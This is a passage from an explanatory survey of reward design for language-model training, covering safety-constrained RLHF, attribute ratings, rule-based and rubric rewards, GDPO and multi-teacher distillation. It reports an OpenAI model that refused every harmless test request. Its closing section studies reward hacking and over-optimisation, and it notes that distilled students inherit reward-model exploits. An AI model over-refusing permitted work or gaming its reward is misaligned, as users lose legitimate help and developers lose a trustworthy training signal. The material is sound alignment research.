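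Developers can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample of its answers, so a model may meet the limit on the sample and exceed it in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this by training under a stricter limit, then testing the model's safety with an allowance for statistical error. The method produced safe models with high probability in experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. But the test checks overall performance, so a model can pass it and still give some harmful answers. A 2026 method called RAD instead constrains the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for many safe answers to offset a few very harmful ones.

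All these methods also depend on the cost model. If it assigns a negative cost to a harmful answer, the assistant can meet the limit more easily by giving that answer more often.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the limit when the model is used rather than during training. In the simplest version, an unchanged language model writes several answers, and a program picks the one with the highest reward minus its cost multiplied by a weight, λ. They prove that, under the best policy for each weight, the average cost never rises as the weight increases, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the right weight, which they call a "shadow price" for harmfulness. Picking among complete answers this way performed nearly as well as methods that retrain the model.

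This partly provides the adaptability that Vamplew and colleagues want. If a developer sets a stricter limit, the program needs only a new weight. The language model still learns nothing about the trade-off, and the program can choose only from the answers the model generates. The guarantee covers only average cost, and the weight may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the prompts used to calculate it.

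## Attribute scores, rules and rubrics combined into one reward

Helpfulness is a mixture of qualities. An answer may be well written but wrong, or correct but much too long, and a single helpfulness score doesn't show which problem it has. Some developers therefore score several narrower qualities and combine the scores into the one number that reinforcement learning needs.

### Five ratings per answer

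*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, for which about 200 annotators rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Together, the other four ratings explained 73 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness correlated most strongly with helpfulness, at 0.85, while complexity and verbosity correlated with it at only about 0.25.

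NVIDIA used the ratings in a method called SteerLM instead of adding them into one reward. SteerLM attaches predicted ratings to example answers and fine-tunes an assistant to write an answer that fits a given set of ratings. A developer can then request high correctness and low verbosity without retraining the assistant. This is close to what Vamplew and colleagues recommend, since the assistant learns from the separate scores. But it learns by imitating examples, so the method doesn't show how well an agent would learn from a vector reward.

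For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA kept the five attributes and improved the ratings. At least three people rated each answer, and NVIDIA discarded about half of the annotations. Agreement between raters on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. NVIDIA then trained reward models with one output for each attribute.

A Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 was right 88.8 per cent of the time on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The same base model scored 66.1 per cent when trained on the original HelpSteer and 73.9 per cent when trained on Anthropic's plain comparisons. Both HelpSteer datasets have the same five attributes, so separating the attributes was not enough to make a good reward model. The five ratings also overlap a great deal, with a correlation of 0.94 between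 correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

NVIDIA's largest HelpSteer2 model led RewardBench in June 2024 with 92.0 per cent, but these results are now mostly of historical interest. NVIDIA returned to comparisons between responses for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Reward models trained on that dataset's roughly 40,000 samples beat the best earlier results on two newer tests by about 10 percentage points.

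### Weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, a reward model from the universities of Illinois and Wisconsin, predicts 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that fixed weights are too rigid for combining so many objectives. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a harmful answer but hardly matters for a mathematics problem.

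They therefore added a gating network, a small network that takes the prompt as input and produces 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is

R = g₁r₁′ + g₂r₂′ + … + g₁₉r₁₉′,

where g is a weight and r′ is a score after a correction for length. The correction was necessary because most of the scores rose with verbosity. It subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity. Nobody sets the weights by hand. The gating network learns them from pairs of answers, with the Bradley-Terry loss.

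A gate can put a suitable answer first for both the sweet recipe and the scam email, which no single weighting of helpfulness and safety did. If it gives safety a weight of 0.1 for the recipe prompt and 0.5 for the scam prompt, the full recipe scores 0.76 and the general tips 0.53. For the scam prompt, the refusal with advice scores 0.55, the bare refusal 0.525 and the email 0.475. Llama 2's switching rule instead put the bare refusal first for that prompt.

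However, the gate uses only the prompt, so all answers to one prompt get the same weights. Among those answers, the score is an ordinary weighted sum and can still rank a good compromise too low.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model of the same size that it was built on. Most of the gain came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. The published table does not include a version with fixed weights, and ArmoRM also learned from additional data, so the gate may explain only part of the gain.

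### Rules for refusals

OpenAI used written rules to control how a model refuses requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that annotators with vague instructions rely on their own habits. For example, when ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm, some preferred answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other regions.

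The method breaks the desired behaviour into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true. Other features group the propositions into classes, from an ideal answer to one with forbidden content. The total reward is

reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

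where each φ is one of these probabilities and w is its weight. There are about 20 features for each kind of desired response.

To set the weights, OpenAI generated four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the rules. It then chose weights that minimise

max(0, 1 + reward of worse answer − reward of better answer)

over all the pairs. This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. If the reward model gives a harmful answer 3 and a good refusal 1, the rules have to favour the refusal by at least 3. The calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which OpenAI used to improve the instructions for the grading model.

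The table gives researchers' judgements of three models as percentages. All three models learned from comparisons of helpfulness. The second also learned from human judgements of safety, and the third also learned from the rules.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
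| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The model trained with rules came second on both measures and first only on F1, which combines the two into a single score and gives them equal importance. A developer who considered any forbidden content unacceptable would choose the model trained on human safety data.

### A rubric for each question

Rules for refusals can apply to thousands of prompts, but a good answer to a medical question has to contain facts specific to that question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The team, at the training-data company Scale AI, had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using reference answers as a guide. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided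 by the total weight of all the criteria. RLVR is the special case in which the only criterion is a correct final answer.

The rubric below is adapted from one of their examples. A patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents) for full correction, but doctors should start with about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. Suppose there are two answers. Answer A correctly calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

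| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | Met | – |
| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 | – | Met |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | Important | 0.7 | – | Met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | Met | – |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 | Met | – |
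| Notes that the condition is severe | Optional | 0.3 | Met | – |
| Warns about correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | – | Met |
| **Total out of 5.3** | | | **2.7** | **2.6** |

Answer A gets a reward of 0.51 and answer B gets 0.49, although A could harm the patient. This problem is obvious from the individual marks but not from the total.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked better than the weighted sum, which they call potentially brittle, though the sum is easier to interpret. In one comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 35.9 per cent. It scored 31.7 per cent when trained with a judge that had only a reference answer, and 23.9 per cent with a judge that had neither. The rubric therefore helped even when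 the judge combined the criteria itself. In the main results, one small OpenAI model served as judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Scores on multiple-choice science questions, which depend much less on a judge, also rose, but by at most 7 per cent in relative terms.

Researchers have since used rubrics both in place of checkers and alongside them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics. Such a rubric could catch the solution described earlier, in which two arithmetic mistakes cancelled out. The survey also reports that one mixture of checkers and rubrics did better than either alone. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) draws on feedback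 from subject experts, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines rubrics with a curriculum.

### How GRPO rescales the total

Adding the marks together loses information. GRPO then loses more by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the spread, which removes the size of the differences between rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with groups of two answers and two pass/fail criteria.

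If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the version used for R1's groups of 16 above.) Training therefore reinforces an answer that meets one criterion as strongly as an answer that meets both. The two answers about bicarbonate differ by only 0.02, but the dangerous one would get +0.71 and the other −0.71.

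Within a larger group, GRPO preserves the order of the totals and the relative gaps between them, but not how one group's gaps compare with another's.

NVIDIA's repair, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps:

1. For each criterion separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each answer, with weights if desired.
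3. Rescale the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of criteria.

The table compares the advantages for two answers, leaving out the third step.

| Criteria met by the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None and one | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| None and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| One and both | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
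| One each, but different ones | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO distinguishes meeting two criteria from meeting one, but it still adds the rescaled scores at the end, so opposite differences can cancel. If there are two equally weighted criteria, its formula gives no signal when three answers all total 1 in different ways, although Liu and colleagues say that it does. Suppose the first two answers meet only criterion one and the third meets only criterion two. The rescaled scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so all three sums are zero.

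Rescaling each score separately also discards the scores' relative sizes, which the plain sum kept. In one of NVIDIA's experiments, the reward for correct tool use ran from −3 to 3 and the reward for correct format from 0 to 1. If only two answers are compared, and one leads by 3 on correctness while the other leads by 1 on format, the first has the higher plain sum, but GDPO scores them equally unless the designer adds weights.

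Even so, GDPO usually did better in the experiments. In the first task below, small models learned to call software tools, and the results are averages over five runs. In the second, they had to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. All figures are percentages.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
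| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" is a little too strong. Across three models and five sets of mathematics problems, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. A simpler fix, not dividing by the standard deviation, also distinguishes rewards of 0 and 1 from rewards of 0 and 2, but the tool-calling model trained that way never learned the required format.

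Other researchers have adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent.

### Choosing the weights

Researchers mostly choose the weights by judgement and then by trial. Gunjal and colleagues assigned their four category weights by hand. In a test where the judge gave one overall score, labelling each criterion with its category didn't help. The model scored 37.2 per cent with the labels and 38.8 without them. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9, so the choice of criteria mattered more than their weighting.

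OpenAI compared its fitted weights with simple ones set by hand, which ranged from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content. With the hand-set weights, only 2.9 per cent of the model's refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying all these weights by 10 raised the figure to 67.5 per cent, and the fitted weights raised it to 76.7 per cent. The multiplication kept the proportions between the rules the same but gave the rules more influence relative to the reward model's score.

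A weight may also fail to make one goal take priority over another. Liu and colleagues wanted correct answers to matter more than short ones, so they reduced the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics. The model clearly wrote more long answers only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With this condition and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7 per cent on AIME, higher than before training, and 12.3 per cent of its answers were too long. The condition also made the effects of changing the weight more predictable. The same kind of condition would fix the bicarbonate rubric by giving no points for the other criteria unless the dose was safe.

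Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, measured how often a bonus changes which answer ranks higher. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The main reward was F1, which here measured how closely the answer matched the correct one, from 0 to 1. The bonus was a score for the evidence the searches had found, also from 0 to 1, multiplied by a weight. On F1 alone, an answer with 0.5 and no evidence ranks above one with 0.4 and all the evidence, but with a bonus weight of 0.25 the second answer ranks higher, with a total of 0.65 against 0.5.

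Before choosing a weight, they applied several to 3,840 saved attempts. The table shows the percentage of 2,617 pairs with unequal F1 whose order the bonus reversed. One version of the bonus counted a piece of evidence only if the model also found the facts that evidence depended on, in any order. The other rewarded any retrieved page that contained the answer.

| Weight on the bonus | Evidence with the facts it depends on | Page with the answer |
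|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 2.45 |
| 1.00 | 1.99 | 3.90 |

They chose 0.25, which also guarantees that a perfect answer outranks a completely wrong one. Reversals were rare, but the attempts came from models that had not yet been trained on this combined reward. A model that learned to pursue the bonus could produce more reversals.

A bonus with a small weight can still have a large effect. When all five attempts at a question have the same F1, only the bonus distinguishes them, and GRPO scales up that difference, so a weight of 0.05 gives practically the same advantages as a weight of 1. The evidence bonus created a training signal in 63 of 332 such groups, whatever its weight.

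Adding a bonus for every piece of evidence, with or without the facts it depended on, raised average F1 on seven sets of questions from 51.3 to 52.6 per cent. Huang and colleagues got a larger gain, to 54.3, by leaving the main reward unchanged and crediting each search for the evidence it found. When they shuffled these credits among different attempts at the same question, the score fell to 52.2. Here the learner benefited from a signal kept separate from the total, although the training algorithm still added the two signals for the words of each search. The researchers did not match the overall strength of the updates in the two methods, which may explain part of the difference.

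### Finding faults with separate scores

OpenAI's first model trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in the test. The team discovered this only after reinforcement learning and traced it to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. With rules, OpenAI could check how sample answers were ranked before training and correct a faulty proposition without collecting new human judgements.

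Liu and colleagues recorded correctness and length separately, and likewise found that the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Huang and colleagues used their evidence score to see what training had improved. Crediting individual searches raised the average share of evidence found from 27.5 to 32.0 per cent, but the model's answers were not consistently better when it had found the same amount of evidence. The model had become better at searching, but there was little sign that it used the results better.

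ArmoRM's scores are harder to read this way. A developer who knew that 60 per cent of a final score came from length would know what to fix, but that share changes with every prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for examining reward models, warns that no single direction inside ArmoRM represents what it rewards. The individual scores can still reveal side effects of training. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains models on pairs of ArmoRM's objectives, then tests them on five, including three not used in training.

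The accuracy of any such diagnosis also depends on the grader. OpenAI's largest grading model judged 94 per cent of propositions correctly and its smallest only 44 per cent, so a developer relying on the smallest would have had a detailed but mostly wrong list of faults.

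## Specialist models merged by distillation

Developers can train each specialist model on its own reward and then merge the specialists by on-policy distillation, which avoids having to weight the rewards against one another. This method, the newest of the training stages described earlier, is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models that use it.

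The main reason for keeping the rewards apart is the see-saw effect, in which one ability improves at another's expense. This effect also occurs in reinforcement-learning runs that mix several fields, because the updates for each field change the same parameters. Keeping the rewards apart also lets teams train specialists in parallel with whatever algorithm and reward suit each field, and a failed run forces only one team to start again (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *MOPD*).

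### The distillation objective

A router assigns each prompt x to a teacher, usually by a label for the prompt's field. The student writes an answer y, and training minimises

average over x and y of (1/|y|) × Σₜ Σᵥ π(v) log( π(v) / π_d(v) ).

Here |y| is the length of the answer, and π(v) and π_d(v) are the probabilities that the student and the assigned teacher give to token v at position t, given what the student has written so far. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

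Suppose the student gives "nut" and "acorn" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. In the simplest implementation, the signal for the token the student wrote is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is +0.47 for "nut" and −0.92 for "acorn". This signal replaces the advantage in GRPO, so developers can reuse their reinforcement-learning software.

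Fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's answers instead. It penalises a student for missing answers the teacher might give, whereas the reverse divergence penalises it for giving answers the teacher rarely would. If a teacher gives two answers equally often and the student always gives the same one, the reverse divergence is only 0.69, but the forward divergence is infinite.

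A teacher can be useful even on problems it cannot solve. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher had failed in all four attempts. These students became about as accurate as those trained on problems the teacher had always solved. Four wrong answers would have given GRPO no signal. Li and colleagues conclude that students learn a teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers to particular problems.

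### DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Solar Open 2

DeepSeek dropped mixed reinforcement learning for V4. It trained specialists for different fields and for three levels of reasoning effort, each level with its own length penalty. The final model offers all three levels, so DeepSeek did not have to find one length penalty to suit every use.

*DeepSeek-V4* still gives each teacher a weight, typically based on its importance. It computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary, because estimates from the sampled token alone vary a lot and often make training unstable. Ma and colleagues did not have this problem when the teachers and student came from the same model. In their test, the sampled-token version did slightly better than one that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens.

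Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters. Xiaomi combined the teacher's signal with an outcome reward, so the advantage of each token was

log( π_d / π ) + α × outcome advantage,

where α sets the influence of the outcome reward. According to Ma and colleagues, distillation raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 89.3 to 94.1 per cent, compared with 93.9 for its teacher. The student scored higher than its teachers on five of seven tests. It was 2.2 points behind on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and 0.8 behind on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems. The outcome reward may have helped the student overtake its teachers, but most of its leads were under one point and could be due to chance.

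Upstage, the Korean company behind Solar Open 2, trained its twelve specialists in three groups of skills:

- mathematics, science and code, for reasoning;
- software engineering, general tool use, search, and work in one or several workspaces, for agents;
- instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention, for preferences and alignment.

Upstage used the divergence as its whole objective. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* argues that adding the rewards again would be largely redundant, because a specialist's reward is "already implicit in its distribution". Without them, the student has to generate only one answer per prompt instead of a group, and Upstage doesn't have to choose a reward weight. Upstage acknowledges that this makes the student less likely to surpass its teachers. Before training the specialists, it ran reinforcement learning on a broad set of mostly scientific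 tasks, so it did not keep all its rewards separate.

### Comparisons with mixed reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with five alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it once, then trained three specialists from that starting point. The table shows what percentage of the gap between the starting model and each specialist the merged models closed. A score above 100 means the merged model did better than the specialist.

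| Method | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Adding the specialists' parameter changes | 73 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
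| MOPD | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

MOPD closed 91 to 95 per cent of the gap in every field and beat mixed reinforcement learning by 5.5 points on average. More than half of that lead comes from software engineering, where MOPD solved only eight more of the 500 tasks than mixed reinforcement learning did (50.4 per cent against 48.8) in a single test run. Mixed reinforcement learning was slightly ahead on AIME 2025 and on one of the two instruction tests.

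MOPD also learned from fewer samples. It approached its teachers on instructions and software after 25,000 to 30,000 samples in each field, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000. But the MOPD figures count only distillation and leave out the 150,000 to 175,000 answers used to train each specialist beforehand.

Ma and colleagues then retrained the mathematics and instruction specialists, starting from the merged model, and distilled them again. This raised the average from 94 to 99 per cent of the original gap.

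In a smaller experiment, *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) trained specialists in mathematics, code and following instructions from a 3-billion-parameter model. Plain distillation closed 35.6 per cent of the gap to the specialists, less than mixed reinforcement learning (49.3 per cent) or simply adding the specialists' parameter changes (71.7 per cent).

The main problem was answer length. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3 per cent of all prompts, but their answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. The training loss counted every token equally, so these answers supplied only 0.99 per cent of the signal. Ma and colleagues' objective divides by the length of each answer, which may partly explain why they did not find the same imbalance.

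Gao and colleagues corrected the imbalance by giving each instruction token about 48 times the weight of a mathematics or code token. They also gave more weight to fields where the student was still far from its teacher, and updated the student's probabilities more often. Together these changes raised the recovered share to 83.4 per cent, close to the 88.0 per cent that three separate students achieved. When they gave more weight to fields where the student was already close to its teacher, training collapsed. Developers who merge specialists therefore still have to choose weights, but for fields and tokens instead of rewards.

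### Conflicting teachers and unfamiliar tasks

Teachers could also push the student in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues measured the probability that each of the three specialists gave to every token the student wrote. On average, the highest probability was only about 13 per cent above the lowest, and it was more than 2.7 times the lowest for 0.62 per cent of tokens. Leaving out the tokens on which the specialists differed most made the student worse, so conflict between teachers does not seem to have been the main problem.

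Li and colleagues found a less direct kind of conflict. When a teacher and student came from the same base model, training on mathematics prompts also moved the student towards the teacher's ability in code and science. That helps if the teacher is better at those subjects, but one mathematics specialist was worse at science than its student, and distillation lowered the student's science score. With several teachers, changing the mix of prompts improved some abilities and weakened others. Routing determines which teacher scores an answer, but it cannot limit the effects to that teacher's field. Merging can therefore bring back the trade-offs between abilities that developers wanted to avoid.

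Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested whether student models keep their other abilities. The students, based on Qwen3-8B, reached 96 to 103 per cent of their teachers' scores on mathematics tests close to the training data. On harder competition problems, they scored 2 to 16 per cent below the model they started from.

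Part of this loss follows from how the researchers classified the tests. They counted a test as familiar only if all three specialists had kept more than 97 per cent of the original model's score, so on every unfamiliar test at least one specialist had already lost at least 3 per cent. But inheritance from the specialists does not explain all of the loss, because when a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, was the teacher, the student still fell 3.7 per cent below its starting point on those tests.

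Mixed reinforcement learning lowered scores on the unfamiliar tests by 15.7 points on average, compared with 11.2 for distillation from several teachers.

Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that combine two skills. They distilled a coding teacher and a long-document teacher into one student, which improved on separate tests of each skill. But on coding tasks that required reading long documents, the student did about as well as before training and worse than either teacher. A more capable teacher and broader training data together removed the losses on unfamiliar mathematics tests, so at least some of these failures come from the choice of teachers and prompts rather than from distillation itself.

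### The reward implied by a teacher

Under certain conditions, a specialist's reward really is implicit in its probabilities, as Upstage claims. Suppose that a specialist has reached the best possible policy for a reward r with a KL penalty of weight β. For each prompt, it maximises

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over the policy's own answers, and π_ref is the reference model. As in the earlier example of a limit on harm, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

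π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

If we now substitute this reward into J for any other policy π, the reference model cancels:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, so a student can maximise the specialist's penalised reward without receiving the reward itself, by minimising its reverse KL divergence from the specialist.

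For example, suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the first answer 73 per cent of the time.

| How often the student gives the first answer | Average reward | Divergence from the best policy | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 73 per cent | 0.73 | 0 | 0.62 |
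| 100 per cent | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In each row, the divergence and the penalised reward add up to 0.62, apart from rounding. Always giving the first answer earns the most reward before the penalty, but matches the teacher poorly.

The outcome reward in MiMo-V2-Flash changes the target. If a developer adds α times the same reward to the distillation objective, the best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp((1/β + α) × r), which is equivalent to using a lighter KL penalty. With α set to 1, the share of the better answer rises from 73 to 88 per cent. This calculation only approximates Xiaomi's method, which rescales rewards within groups, but it shows how such a student could outperform its teacher.

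With several specialists that share a reference model, minimising the average divergence is the same as maximising the average of

r_d(x, y) / β_d − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where d is the teacher assigned to prompt x. Each answer still has a single implied reward, but the prompt decides which specialist's reward it is. In Solar Open 2, a prompt for the safety specialist brings no credit from the human-preference specialist's reward. DeepSeek-R1's last round of reinforcement learning switched between rewards in a similar way.

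Without routing, distillation would bring back the fixed weighted sum. If every teacher scored every answer, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the best student would be proportional to

π_ref × exp( Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / βᵢ ),

which is also the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. The objective in *DeepSeek-V4* looks like such a sum, but the accompanying explanation says that the student learns from the specialist relevant to each task.

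*MOPD-Router* compares an equal average of three teachers with a method that chooses among them at each token. On prompts without field labels, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 47.9 per cent across nine tests with the equal average and 53.8 per cent with the per-token method. On labelled prompts, the per-token method also beat the usual method of assigning one teacher to each prompt, by about 4 points. A mathematics prompt may call for programming at one point and a particular answer format at another, so a single label can leave out useful teachers.

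### When the teacher is not the optimum

Real specialists do not fully meet the conditions of the derivation. Training usually stops before the policy is optimal, and the objective that Wang and colleagues give for their specialists has no KL penalty. One can still calculate an implied reward for any teacher by comparing its probabilities with those of a reference model. Matching the teacher maximises this implied reward, which may differ from the reward the developer intended. For example, if a specialist has learned to exploit a faulty reward model, the student will learn the same exploit.

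The specialists may also lack a shared reference model. Ma and colleagues started all their specialists and the student from the same fine-tuned model, as did Gao and colleagues. DeepSeek and Upstage fine-tuned each specialist on examples from its own field before training it with reinforcement learning. The implied reward, measured relative to a common starting model, then also favours the style and habits of those examples, whether or not the specialist's reward did.

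Teachers from a different model family or size can cause more serious problems. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with the much larger and stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the initial divergence was about five times as large. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 to 51.6 per cent during distillation, whereas the original specialist had raised it to 65.3. With the version of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell to 0.4. Li and colleagues found a milder effect. Their students still improved with stronger teachers of a different origin, but less than with weaker teachers of the same origin.

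The derivation also applies to whole answers, but the usual training signal only approximates the exact divergence. The exact divergence adds up the differences at all tokens and includes the effect of early tokens on everything the student writes afterwards. The sampled-token signal scores each token only by the teacher's immediate preference, and dividing by length makes a difference of the same size count for less in a long answer. These choices matter only when the student can't match every teacher perfectly on every prompt, in which case they help determine which abilities it loses.

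## Reward gaming and the case against a single objective

Vamplew and colleagues argue that maximising one number is unsafe even if it produces intelligence, partly because of reward hacking. But a reward can fail either by leaving out something people care about or by mismeasuring what it is supposed to measure. Adding objectives should help with the first problem. The second requires better measurement, since several bad measures may be as easy to exploit as one.

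### Over-optimisation

Developers can't afford to have people rate every answer during RLHF, so they rarely see how true quality changes as the reward model's score rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which served as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

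The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

They tested two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

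best-of-*n*: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

α mostly describes the early gain and β the later loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-*n* sampling peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives 0.75, no better than choosing from six. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

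Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping sooner would have, but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Over-optimisation in this experiment comes from the proxy's inaccuracy. The gold score is also a single number, but maximising it directly would not have made it fall. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall, since under simple assumptions noise slows the gold score's rise without reversing it. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the answers have become too long. The experiment cannot show whether the gold score itself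 leaves out something people want.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the same pattern with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

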